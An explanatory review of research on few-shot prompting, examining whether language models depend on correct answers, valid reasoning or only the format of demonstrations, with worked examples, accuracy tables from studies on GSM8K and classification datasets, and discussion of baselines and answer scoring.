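# Do correct answers in few-shot chain-of-thought demonstrations matter, or only their format?

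## The parts of a worked demonstration and how each can be tested

Few-shot chain-of-thought prompting gives a language model a few worked examples, called demonstrations, before a similar problem that it has to solve. Each demonstration contains a problem, the reasoning, and the answer. The method sharply raised scores on mathematical word problems when it appeared in 2022, but it is less clear whether the model uses the demonstrations' correct answers, their reasoning, or only the layout they give for a reply.

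### Prompting with and without demonstrations

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. The mathematical experiments below usually use greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt normally produces the same reply. The prompt does not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so a demonstration can affect the reply only as part of the text the model uses to predict the next token.

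Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced OpenAI's model GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, along with the terms the field uses. In few-shot prompting, the user puts several solved cases before the new one (they typically used 10 to 100). In zero-shot prompting, the user gives only an instruction. They considered the zero-shot setting unfairly hard in some cases, because an instruction can leave the form of the reply open. For example, a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash does not specify what the table should contain. A demonstration shows both how to do the task and what a finished reply looks like, and most of the difficulty in this subject comes from separating the effects of the two.

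In early few-shot work, each demonstration paired a question with only its answer, which is called direct prompting. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added a rationale between the two, meaning a few sentences of reasoning that lead to the answer. They wrote eight such demonstrations by hand and used the same eight for nearly all their sets of word problems. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the accuracy of Google's largest PaLM model rose from 17.9% with direct prompting to 56.9% with chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting. GPT-3 rose from 15.6% to 46.9%, and Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, from 19.7% to 63.1%.

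Small models gained nothing from the rationales and produced fluent but illogical reasoning; the 8-billion-parameter PaLM's score fell from 4.9% to 4.1%. The largest PaLM also gained nothing on single-step problems, scoring 94.1% with or without rationales. The rationales helped when a problem needed several steps and the model was large enough to carry them out. Wei and colleagues also ran ablations on the rationales, removing or altering one component to see how much performance depended on it.

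A second 2022 result complicates the story. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the demonstrations altogether and added one sentence to the prompt, "Let's think step by step." They compared four settings on a single model, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had instruction-tuned, that is, trained further to follow instructions. These are its accuracies on GSM8K:

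| | No written reasoning | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Eight demonstrations | 15.6% | 48.7% |

Eight correct answers without rationales raised the score by about 5 points, and two raised it by exactly the same amount. The one added sentence raised it by 30 points. Replacing that sentence with eight full demonstrations added another 8 points, but with only two demonstrations the score was 41.3%, barely above the zero-shot score with the added sentence. For this model, then, most of the gain from written reasoning did not require a solved example.

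The zero-shot CoT score of 40.7% includes some help with format that demonstrations would otherwise have had to supply, which complicates the comparison. Kojima and colleagues used two prompts. The first draws out the reasoning, and the second repeats it and adds an opening such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", which the model completes with a number. Few-shot prompting needs no second prompt because every demonstration already ends in a fixed phrase.

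### One demonstration in four altered forms

The first of the eight demonstrations that Wei and colleagues wrote concerns trees in a grove. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, used it again with newer models, and their version shows all the parts an experimenter can change. In slightly shortened wording, they are:

- The question: a grove has 15 trees, workers plant more today, and afterwards there are 21; how many did they plant?
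- The rationale: the grove had 15 trees at first and 21 after the planting, so the workers planted 21 - 15 = 6.
- The answer line, which closes the reply: "So the answer is 6."
- The template, the fixed wording around all this. It consists of the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" and an instruction to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box (`\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a frame).

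Only the template stays the same across demonstrations. It also surrounds the test question, so the model still receives the instruction even if every demonstration is unreadable.

The table gives the demonstration intact and in four altered forms. The template is the same in all five.

| Form | Question | Rationale and answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | As above | The grove had 15 trees at first and 21 after the planting, so the workers planted 21 - 15 = 6. So the answer is 6. |
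| Wrong final answer | As above | The grove had 15 trees at first and 21 after the planting, so the workers planted 21 - 15 = 6. So the answer is 8. |
| Invalid rationale | As above | The grove had 15 trees at first and 9 of them were old, so the workers planted 15 - 9 = 6. So the answer is 6. |
| Shuffled words | As above | 15 planted the = at so 21 trees 6 answer first - the grove 15 is and planting had workers The 6 after So 21 the |
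| "xxx" throughout | xxx | xxx xxx xxx |

It is hard to change one part of a demonstration without affecting the others. The wrong final answer contradicts the rationale before it, so it tests inconsistency as well as falsehood. The invalid rationale introduces an unexplained 9 so that it can still arrive at 6. If the error had carried into the answer line, two parts would have changed, and either could have caused a fall in accuracy. Experiments also differ in how much they alter. Some replace the whole demonstration with meaningless placeholder text, while others leave the question readable or keep the closing phrase.

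### Three hypotheses and what they predict

Under the *answer hypothesis*, the model depends on correct answers because it works out what to compute from questions paired with their true results. Under the *reasoning hypothesis*, it depends on the content of the rationales for its method. Under the *format hypothesis*, it depends only on the shape of the reply, which here means a few short sentences of working followed by a number in a set place. Each hypothesis, taken alone, predicts the following pattern of accuracy on the test questions.

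| Altered form | Answer hypothesis | Reasoning hypothesis | Format hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answer | Falls | Little change | Little change |
| Invalid rationale | Little change | Falls | Little change |
| Shuffled words | Falls, since nothing marks the 6 as the answer | Falls | Falls, unless the template is enough to convey the layout |
| "xxx" throughout | Falls to the zero-shot level | Falls to the zero-shot level | Falls to the zero-shot level, unless the template is enough |

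Wrong answers and invalid rationales distinguish the hypotheses. Shuffling and blanking damage everything at once, so a fall in accuracy is compatible with all three. They are more informative when accuracy holds. If a model does as well with "xxx" as with the intact text, it didn't need the readable part of the demonstrations and relied on the template or on what it had already learned in training. Each hypothesis can also be partly true, to a degree that varies between models.

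Falsifying the content of a demonstration tests whether a model follows what it is shown, while removing the content tests whether the model needs it. Reports of this research can easily confuse the two. A strong model might solve grade-school problems unaided, yet copy a bad method when eight demonstrations in a row use one. Falsifying the content would then hurt its performance, but removing it would not. A weaker model might need to see that a reply consists of steps followed by a number, even if it doesn't matter whether the steps are sound. Removing the content would then hurt its performance, but falsifying it would not. An experiment that replaces content with "xxx" therefore can't show that wrong demonstrations are safe, nor can a wrong-answer experiment show that demonstrations are unnecessary.

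A false demonstration also keeps much that is true. The invalid rationale above still shows that the solver should pick numbers, relate them in an equation and state the result, and it uses the right operation, subtraction. If accuracy stays high with this rationale, the validity of the steps mattered little, but the model may still have relied heavily on the general kind of reasoning shown.

Any fall needs two reference points, the score with intact demonstrations and the score with none. The share of the benefit that survives an alteration is

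(altered score − zero-shot score) / (intact score − zero-shot score).

The conclusion can depend on which zero-shot score is used as the baseline. Using the figures from Kojima and colleagues, suppose that some altered demonstrations scored 44.7%. They would have kept 90% of the benefit measured against the plain zero-shot score of 10.4%, but only half measured against the zero-shot CoT score of 40.7%. The second comparison is usually fairer because the model writes out its reasoning in both conditions. If intact demonstrations score no higher than zero-shot CoT, there is no benefit to divide up, so testing altered ones can show whether the alteration does harm but not which part of the demonstration was useful.

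### GSM8K, MATH and their scorers

Much of the evidence on mathematical reasoning comes from two sets of problems. One is GSM8K, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) published in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. It has about 8,500 problems written by people, including 1,319 in the test set. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and the researchers thought a bright middle school pupil should be able to solve them all. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, and 16 people share them equally. The solution calculates that she baked 8 dozen, converts that to 96 cookies, and divides by 16 to get 6 each.

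MATH is harder. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, assembled 12,500 problems from American high school competitions, 5,000 of them for testing, in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty. One of the gentler ones asks how many different pairs Tom can choose from a red, a green and a blue marble and three identical yellow ones. (Seven: one pair of yellows and six pairs of mixed colours.)

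The number of problems in a test limits how small an effect an ablation can detect. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* problems correctly, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Near 50% accuracy, this is about 1.4 percentage points on GSM8K and 0.7 on MATH. A one-point difference between two sets of demonstrations on GSM8K is therefore very weak evidence by itself that one set works better.

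Accuracy on both benchmarks normally measures only the final answer. A scoring program extracts that answer from the model's text and compares it with the reference answer. A model can therefore get credit for a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning, although this seems to be rare on free-response arithmetic. Wei and colleagues read 50 correct GSM8K replies from one model and found at most two with faulty reasoning.

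Extraction is the more troublesome step, and the rules vary:

- For few-shot replies, Kojima and colleagues looked for the phrase "The answer is" and took the first number after it. If the phrase was missing, they searched backwards from the end of the reply.
- *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) describes a GSM8K scorer that takes the last number in the reply, wherever it stands, and requires an exact match.
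- Hendrycks and colleagues had their MATH scorer take whatever is inside the box and accept equivalent forms, so that 0.5 and 1/2 count as the same.
- The research organisation Epoch AI evaluates models on the most difficult MATH problems, and the rules in Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5* give no points to a reply that does not put its answer after the word "ANSWER:".

A model can solve a problem and still be marked wrong under any of these rules. Suppose a reply puts the correct answer, 6, in the box and then remarks that the workers had hoped to plant 12. A last-number scorer records 12 and marks the reply wrong. Cheng and colleagues found this kind of error in widely used GSM8K software. Demonstrations that all end in "So the answer is" make such errors less likely, so they can raise the measured score without the model solving any more problems. Higher accuracy alone therefore does not show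 that the model's reasoning improved.

The strongest current models score near the ceiling on both MATH and GSM8K. In 2021 the models that Hendrycks and colleagues tried on MATH scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the best models were approaching or exceeding the ceiling of MATH-500, a subset of the test. The developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer reported a score on it. The leaderboard site CodeSOTA lists GSM8K as saturated at the frontier. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) define saturation as the point where scores near the ceiling no longer reliably separate the leading models. Demonstrations can hardly improve a model that already solves almost every problem zero-shot, so ablations that test what demonstrations contribute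 need weaker models or harder problems.

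## Wrong labels in classification demonstrations

The debate over false demonstrations began in classification, where a model assigns each text a label from a short list. These experiments use direct prompting, in which each demonstration pairs an input, such as a film review, with a label, such as "positive". Because the label is the whole answer, researchers can falsify it without changing anything else.

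### Random labels from the correct list

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six language models, ranging from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. It used each model in two ways and counted these as 12 models. The ordinary method picks the label that the model rates most probable after the test input, while the channel method puts each label before the input and picks the one that makes the input most probable. The tests covered 16 classification datasets and 10 multiple-choice datasets, but the two largest models were run on only six of the 26.

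Each prompt normally held 16 demonstrations. In one condition the labels were correct. In another, the researchers drew every label at random from the dataset's own list, so that a sentence reporting higher revenue in Finland and Sweden might carry the label "neutral" instead of "positive". Random labels lowered scores by between 0 and 5 points, depending on the model. The average fall was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. (The classification scores are F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms.)

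Min and colleagues then changed other parts of the demonstrations, keeping the labels random.

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Unrelated sentences from a news corpus replace the inputs | Falls by 3 to 16 points in three of four setups |
| Random English words replace the labels | Falls by 5 to 16 points with the ordinary method, by 0 to 2 with the channel method |
| Only the inputs or only the labels remain, so nothing shows them in pairs | Close to the score with no demonstrations, or worse |

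They concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the set of labels, the kind of text, and that each text is paired with a label. On this account, the model has already learned in training to associate good reviews with the word "positive", and the demonstrations only prompt it to use that association. This is close to the format hypothesis, but "format" has to cover more than the shape of the reply. The set of labels is also content, and removing it lowered performance more than pairing texts with the wrong labels did.

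Even in these experiments, the pairing of inputs with labels sometimes mattered. When every label was wrong, MetaICL, a small model trained specifically to use demonstrations, still got 92% of the benefit of demonstrations in classification. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model without that training, lost nearly 10 points.

### What the average hides

Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, repeated the test on 17 classification datasets and analyzed each separately. They varied the percentage of correct labels, *s*, and fitted a straight line to the accuracy, *y* = β₀ + β₁*s*. The slope β₁ measures how much accuracy depends on correct labels. It reached 0.309 across the datasets, so going from all correct to all wrong labels lowers accuracy by about 31 points.

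The slopes varied widely. These are GPT-J's accuracies on four of the datasets, in per cent:

| Dataset | No demonstrations | Correct labels | Random labels | All labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 75.46 | 90.25 | 53.58 | 49.40 |
| TREC (type of question) | 21.60 | 49.24 | 28.08 | 17.92 |
| Medical question pairs (same meaning or not) | 49.51 | 50.92 | 50.36 | 44.92 |
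| WNLI (does one sentence follow from another) | 56.34 | 46.76 | 46.48 | 48.45 |

Random labels lowered GPT-J's score by 37 points on SST-2, 21 on TREC and less than one on medical questions and WNLI. The mean loss of about 15 points is not typical of any of the four. On medical questions and WNLI, GPT-J did no better than chance even with correct labels, so random labels could hardly lower its score. Yoo and colleagues found more generally that where the slope was below 0.1, the model could hardly do the task. Including such datasets in an average pulls the apparent effect of labels towards zero.

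The channel method and more detailed task descriptions reduced the dependence on labels, while additional demonstrations increased it. With random labels on SST-2, GPT-J lost 37 points and the larger GPT-NeoX lost 3.

The most striking result in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* is GPT-J's fall on a hate-speech dataset, from 80.48% with correct labels to 13.96% with all of them wrong. Most of that fall probably came from changed label proportions. One class makes up nearly nine-tenths of the test messages, and making every label wrong also makes that class rare in the prompt. When the researchers shuffled the correct labels among the demonstrations, which breaks the pairing but keeps the proportions, GPT-J scored 87.69%. To check for the effect of proportions, Yoo and colleagues used equal numbers of each label on the unbalanced datasets, and the average slope was still 0.308 for GPT-J and 0.189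 for GPT-NeoX.

### Why random labels are a weak test

If a prompt contains 16 film reviews, eight good and eight bad, and a coin toss decides each label, eight labels are correct on average. With eight correct labels, the prompt supports the ordinary rule ("positive" means a good review) exactly as much as the reversed rule ("positive" means a bad one). If the experimenter instead makes every label wrong, all 16 demonstrations support the reversed rule.

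A model could make full use of every label and still appear to perform about as well with random labels as with correct ones. Suppose its training favours the ordinary rule by odds of 1,024 to 1, and each correct label doubles these odds while each wrong label halves them. After *c* correct and *w* wrong labels, the odds are 1,024 × 2^(*c* − *w*) to 1.

| Labels | Correct | Wrong | Odds for the ordinary rule |
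|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 16 | 0 | About 67 million to 1 |
| Random (typical draw) | 8 | 8 | 1,024 to 1 |
| All flipped | 0 | 16 | 1 to 64 |

The number of correct labels varies by chance, but this imaginary model would still favor the ordinary rule in about 99% of random draws. It would lose about a point of accuracy with random labels and get almost everything wrong with flipped ones. Flipped labels are as consistent as correct ones, so they test whether a model will adopt a different rule, while random labels test whether it tolerates noise.

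With more than two classes, fewer random labels are correct (a quarter, for four classes), but the wrong ones are spread across the other classes, so they don't support any single wrong rule. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, compared random labels with consistently wrong ones on 14 datasets, using 40 demonstrations. When they consistently gave each class another class's label, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower than with correct labels, compared with 15 points lower for random labels.

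### Flipped and meaningless labels

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped a growing share of the labels in the demonstrations and scored the models' answers against the correct labels. A model that followed the flipped labels perfectly would score 0%, and one that ignored them would keep its usual score. Most small models' accuracy stayed roughly the same. The GPT-3 models' accuracy fell only to about chance. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it followed the reversed rule most of the time.

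The researchers also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", which have no connection to the task. A model can then succeed only by inferring from the demonstrations which word goes with which kind of text. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On RTE, which also tests whether one sentence follows from another, two smaller Codex models scored at chance level while the largest scored above 80%.

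Instruction tuning had a mixed effect. Google's instruction-tuned PaLM models did better than the base models when the labels were "foo" and "bar". With flipped labels, their accuracy never fell clearly below guessing, whereas that of the base models fell as low as 31%. The tuning seems to have strengthened the models' reliance on the labels' usual meanings more than their ability to learn new ones.

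Later work supports the trend with size, although the difference between small and large models is less sharp than these results suggest. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) followed a similar procedure with 16 demonstrations and again found that flipped labels affected larger models more. But flipped labels also affected a small model in Krishna Kumar's *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025). Given eight SST-2 demonstrations, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had an accuracy of 92.5% with correct labels and 47.4% with flipped ones. With flipped labels, the model no longer applied the usual labels reliably, but it had not adopted the reversed ones either.

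Correct definitions in the prompt don't fully protect a model from false labels in the demonstrations. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models sort reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 categories. They swapped labels such as "assassination" and "terrorism" in the demonstrations but left the correct definitions in the prompt. The F1 score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 0.806 to 0.430. For each test report, their software chose the 20 most similar labelled reports as demonstrations, which probably increased the false labels' effect compared with random selection.

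### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, explained much of this disagreement by separating two abilities. In *task recognition*, the model identifies a familiar task from the demonstrations and applies what it learned in training. In *task learning*, it picks up the rule that connects these particular inputs with these labels. If a model only recognises the task, its prediction *y* for a test input *x* does not depend on which label goes with which demonstration:

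*p*(*y* | *x*, {(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ)}) = *p*(*y* | *x*, {*x*ᵢ}, {*y*ᵢ}).

Here *xᵢ* and *yᵢ* are the inputs and labels of the demonstrations. The left side gives the model the pairs, and the right side gives it only the two separate collections.

Pan and colleagues measured recognition by assigning the real labels at random, and learning by consistently replacing each label with an arbitrary symbol, such as a number, in prompts that did not describe the task. They tested three families of models on 16 datasets. Scores with random labels changed little with model size or the number of demonstrations. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat guessing by about 10 points with eight randomly labeled demonstrations. Scores with symbols started low but rose with both model size and the number of demonstrations, and the largest models eventually did better with symbols than with random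 labels.

Accuracy with random labels is an imperfect measure of recognition, because the labels can also mislead a model that learns from the demonstrations. GPT-J scored 53.58% on SST-2 with random labels and 75.46% with no demonstrations, so the wrong labels must have done some harm. Pan and colleagues also acknowledge that a model might handle arbitrary symbols by matching them to concepts from its training, which would be an advanced form of recognition.

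In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) asked models to identify who had written each message in a private exchange between two of the paper's authors. The messages could not have been in the training data, and the models could learn the writers' styles only from the labelled demonstrations. All but one of the models did better than guessing. This is strong evidence that language models can learn a rule from correct labels, at least when they have no other source for it.

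Kossen and colleagues also gave four reasons why Min and colleagues had seen so little effect:

- They measured whether the chosen label was right, but not how much probability the model gave it. Random labels often reduce a model's confidence before they change its choice.
- They mostly used 16 demonstrations, and the harm from random labels grows with longer prompts.
- Only one of their models had more than 20 billion parameters.
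- Some of their tasks may have been too hard for the models, leaving scores near guessing.

Kossen and colleagues measured predicted probabilities and found that random labels made the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 worse on all nine of their datasets. When the labels were flipped, their models predicted the reversed label better than chance, including some models that Jerry Wei and colleagues would have expected to ignore the reversal. But they remained less certain than with ordinary labels, and adding demonstrations eventually stopped narrowing the gap. The models learned "A" and "B" as labels more slowly than the real labels but faster than flipped ones, as one would expect if their training makes the reversal harder to learn.

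### How false labels affect the layers of a model

Researchers can convert a language model's internal state after any of its layers into a provisional prediction. Halawi and colleagues did this for prompts with correct labels and prompts with false ones. In GPT-J, accuracy was similar for both kinds of prompt through the early layers. It usually diverged between layers 13 and 14, then rose with correct labels and fell with false ones. When the researchers switched off everything after layer 16, accuracy with false labels rose from 37.4% to 47.7%, while accuracy with correct labels fell only from 65.5% to 64.0%.

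They traced part of the effect to attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In one toy prompt, the demonstrations label vegetables such as tomato and garlic as "sport". When the model reaches the word "beet", certain heads in its later layers attend to the labels of the earlier vegetables and raise the probability of "sport". Removing five of these heads, about 1% of the total, reduced the accuracy gap between correct and false demonstrations by 38.9% on average. Removing five random heads had little effect.

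This is hard to reconcile with the view that only format matters, because the heads respond to which label follows which kind of input. But the heads do not explain the whole effect, since more than half of the gap remained after the removal.

### Why the results do not transfer directly to worked solutions

In classification, the demonstrations usually display every possible answer, and models can become strongly constrained to the answers displayed. In Liu's *In-Context Fixation* (2026), six base models of up to 8 billion parameters scored 12% or less on a simple task of telling dogs from cats when all eight demonstrations carried the same wrong label. With nonsense words as labels, the models put much of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on the correct answer, "dog". A model that limited itself to the demonstrated answers in mathematics would fail almost every problem,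 because the answer to a new problem is normally not among the eight it has seen.

Arithmetic also has no obvious equivalent of a flipped label. If the demonstrations consistently swap "positive" and "negative", the model can apply the same rule to the next review, but changing the number of planted trees from 6 to 8 gives it no rule for a problem about cookies unless every demonstration contains the same kind of error. A random number may also be implausibly large or have the wrong units, so it changes more than the pairing of question and answer. Min and colleagues left out open-ended tasks in general because they saw no simple way to break that pairing while keeping the answers realistic.

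Correct pairs can matter more when outputs are open-ended. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) shuffled the labels of audio clips in demonstrations for two models that take sound as input. The models kept to the required output format, but their speech transcription got worse. A model can learn most of what it needs to know about the possible answers from a small set of labels, but it can learn very little about the words in a new recording from another clip's transcript.

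The largest difference between classification and chain-of-thought demonstrations is the rationale. In a chain-of-thought demonstration, the wrong answer follows several sentences that may still show a sound method, and the model writes its own reasoning before it answers. It could use the demonstrated method without reproducing the wrong answer. It could also copy an invalid method from demonstrations whose final answers are all correct, and no experiment that changes only the labels can detect this.

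## Invalid reasoning with the format kept

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) tested whether models copy invalid reasoning from their demonstrations. They wrote rationales that look like worked solutions but do not lead logically to an answer, and measured how well models solved new problems when prompted with them.

### Eight invalid rationales

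Wang and colleagues took the eight demonstrations that Wei and colleagues wrote for word problems, tidied them slightly and rewrote every rationale by hand. Each new rationale still starts by restating the facts in the question. The later steps do not solve the problem, but they produce a number, and the demonstration ends with "The answer is" as before.

In one of the problems, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. How many are left? In slightly shortened wording, the two versions of the demonstration are:

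| Version | Rationale and answer line |
|---|---|
| Valid | Leah had 32 chocolates and her sister 42, which makes 32 + 42 = 74. They ate 35, so 74 - 35 = 39 are left. The answer is 39. |
| Invalid | Leah had 32 chocolates and her sister 42, so the sister had 42 - 32 = 10 more. They ate 35, and 10 + 35 = 45, so 45 - 6 = 39 are left. The answer is 39. |

The difference of 10 is true but useless, and the 6 comes from nowhere.

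To save money, the researchers tested four models on a random sample of 800 questions from the GSM8K test set. The models were OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and its successor, text-davinci-003, and Google's PaLM and its instruction-tuned counterpart, Flan-PaLM. The PaLM model was probably smaller than the one that scored 56.9% in Wei and colleagues' tests.

They also used Bamboogle, a set of 125 factual questions that each combine several facts, and put four demonstrations in the prompt. One demonstration asks for the grandchild of Dambar Shah, a king of Gorkha. The valid rationale goes from Dambar Shah to his son and then to the son's child, Rudra Shah. The invalid one goes from Dambar Shah to his kingdom, then to its founder, and then to the founder's child, whom it also calls Rudra Shah.

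### How much of the gain survived

These are the accuracies on GSM8K, in per cent, with two ways of expressing what survived:

| Model | Direct prompting | Valid rationales | Invalid rationales | Invalid score as a share of valid score | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 15.4 | 48.5 | 39.5 | 81% | 73% |
| text-davinci-003 | 15.2 | 54.5 | 51.5 | 94% | 92% |
| PaLM | 15.0 | 37.0 | 31.8 | 86% | 76% |
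| Flan-PaLM | 21.8 | 63.8 | 64.4 | 101% | 101% |

Wang and colleagues summarised their results as invalid rationales achieving "over 80-90% of the performance" of chain-of-thought prompting. That figure is the ratio of the two scores, and it flatters the invalid rationales, because a model keeps part of its score even if the rationales do nothing for it. Direct prompting alone gives text-davinci-002 32% of its CoT score. The share of the gain leaves that part out:

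(39.5 − 15.4) / (48.5 − 15.4) = 24.1 / 33.1 ≈ 73%.

Even the 73% figure depends on using direct prompting as the baseline. Kojima and colleagues got 40.7% from text-davinci-002 with no demonstrations, only an instruction to think step by step. The invalid demonstrations scored 39.5%. The two studies used different samples and extracted answers differently, so the gap of about one point means little, but the comparison suggests that the invalid demonstrations helped this model no more than the instruction did. The valid demonstrations scored about 8 points higher than the instruction alone, so against this baseline, making them invalid removed nearly all of their benefit.

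The fall for text-davinci-002 is also too large to be noise. On 196 of the 800 questions, only one of the two prompts led to a correct answer. It was the prompt with valid rationales on 134 of these and the one with invalid rationales on 62. If validity made no difference, each count would be about 98, with a standard error of 7, so the actual split is about five standard errors away. This shows a moderate systematic difference between the prompts. Wang and colleagues thought such a difference unlikely, and took the 62 questions as a sign that validity and performance are only weakly connected. The 3-point fall for text-davinci-003 is much less certain.

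The model's replies are better evidence for their view. In one test question, Julie is reading a 120-page book. She read 12 pages yesterday and twice as many today, and tomorrow she wants to read half of what remains. In the example Wang and colleagues print, direct prompting produced the answer 18. After the invalid demonstrations, the model worked out that she had read 24 pages today and 36 in all, that 84 remained, and that half of those is 42, which is correct. The researchers found that almost all the correct answers came with sound reasoning like this, without the unexplained subtraction of 6 from the demonstrations.

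They also measured the share of necessary intermediate numbers that appeared in the replies. For text-davinci-002, invalid rationales lowered it only from 43.9% to 39.8%. To compare the errors, they read 20 replies that were wrong only with invalid rationales and 20 that were wrong only with valid ones. Misunderstandings of the question accounted for 11 errors in one group and 9 in the other, and the rest were missing steps and miscalculations. Samples of 20 would reveal only a large change in the kinds of mistakes.

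### What the invalid demonstrations left correct

Seven of the eight invalid GSM8K demonstrations still end with the correct answer. The exception is a problem about a man who has 58 golf balls and loses 23 one day and 2 the next. Its rationale ends with 37 balls instead of 33. The experiment therefore tests whether the reasoning has to be valid, but gives very little evidence on whether the answers have to be correct.

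Every equation in the eight invalid rationales is also true, including 45 - 6 = 39. The mistake is in the choice of what to calculate. A model could still learn from them to take numbers from the question, combine them in short equations and calculate accurately. As Wang and colleagues note, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh ran a different test, using false calculations such as 5 + 4 = 7.

The Bamboogle demonstrations test invalid reasoning less cleanly, because two of the four also end in a wrong answer. One gives the wrong man as the longer-lived of two, and the other gives intoxication as the cause of death of a fashion designer who was shot. The F1 score for text-davinci-002's final answers fell from 45.2 to 39.4, while the share of intermediate facts it found fell only from 45.2% to 44.4%. The wrong answers may have contributed to the drop in F1, but the design cannot separate their effect from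 that of the invalid reasoning.

Later work gives a reason to vary the answer line separately from the reasoning. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) gave models a worked solution to the same question they had to answer, with errors in the last third. Accuracy for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model fell by 76 points when the solution ended in an answer line, but by only 4 when that line was removed. The model was mostly copying the stated answer. Few-shot demonstrations answer different questions from the one being tested, so the result does not carry over directly, but it does show that a final answer line can affect a model's output more than the reasoning before it.

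### Relevance and order

If the model can do without valid steps, something else in the rationales must account for the rest of the gain. To find it, Wang and colleagues divided each rationale into two components. "Bridging objects" are the numbers and equations, or the people and things in a factual question. "Language templates" are the words around them, which differ from one demonstration to the next. (They are part of the rationale, unlike the fixed template of labels and instructions, so "wording" is a clearer name.)

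Numbers have *relevance* if they come from the question, and wording has *relevance* if it is about the same things as the question and works towards answering it. Either component has *coherence* if its parts are in the right order, so that no step depends on a later one. The invalid rationales largely keep both properties. The chocolates version uses 32, 42 and 35, is about Leah and her sister throughout, and builds each step on the one before, apart from the stray 6.

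Wang and colleagues then started again from the valid rationales and destroyed each property in turn. They made the numbers irrelevant by substituting random ones, and the wording irrelevant by borrowing it from a rationale for another problem. To destroy coherence, they shuffled the numbers, the wording or both. The accuracies on GSM8K, in per cent, were:

| Change | The chocolates demonstration | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
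|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (valid rationales) | 32 + 42 = 74, then 74 - 35 = 39; answer 39 | 48.5 | 54.5 | 37.0 | 63.8 |
| Numbers out of order | Leah starts with 74 and ends with 42; answer 39 | 35.8 | 50.4 | 33.5 | 65.8 |
| Numbers irrelevant | 19 + 31 = 50, then 50 - 29 = 21; answer 21 | 27.5 | 47.2 | 21.2 | 64.6 |
| Wording out of order | The sisters eat before the text says what they had; answer 39 | 25.8 | 41.9 | 21.9 | 63.9 |
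| Wording irrelevant | Patricia grows her hair, with the correct sums; answer 39 | 32.8 | 51.8 | 20.4 | 64.9 |
| Both out of order | Both kinds of shuffling; answer 39 | 23.1 | 31.0 | 24.1 | 64.2 |
| Both irrelevant | Patricia grows her hair, with the random numbers; answer 21 | 11.0 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 64.5 |

When both components of the demonstrations were irrelevant, text-davinci-002 scored 11.0%, less than the 15.4% it got with direct prompting. Each demonstration still had a few short sentences, some correct equations and the usual closing phrase. If only format mattered, accuracy should have changed little, so format alone was not enough for this model. Wang and colleagues read 20 of its replies and found that 15 were unrelated to the question. Many were about cats and dogs or passengers and buses, which the researchers suspect are common subjects in the mathematical part of the training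 data. When the demonstrations had shuffled wording, so did 14 of 20 replies.

The model thus copied irrelevance and disorder, although it had not copied invalid reasoning. This is probably because the eight invalid rationales each contain a different error and so, like random labels, don't support any one wrong rule. Eight rationales that all ignore their questions do support one, which is to ignore the question, and it is easy to follow. If so, Wang and colleagues' result shows that models tolerate varied errors in reasoning, but not that they would tolerate the same error repeated eight times.

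The order of the steps matters in training as well as in prompting. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) reports that when models were fine-tuned on long worked solutions, deleting, inserting or shuffling whole steps lowered accuracy far more than changing the content within steps. This is only a parallel to few-shot prompting, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights.

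Substituting irrelevant numbers in the demonstrations is the closest to a test of wrong answers, because it makes all eight final answers wrong for their questions. Scores fell by 21 points for text-davinci-002, 16 for PaLM and 7 for text-davinci-003. But the answers are still consistent with the rationales, and every other number has changed too, so the drop may come from the mismatch between rationale and question rather than from the wrong answers.

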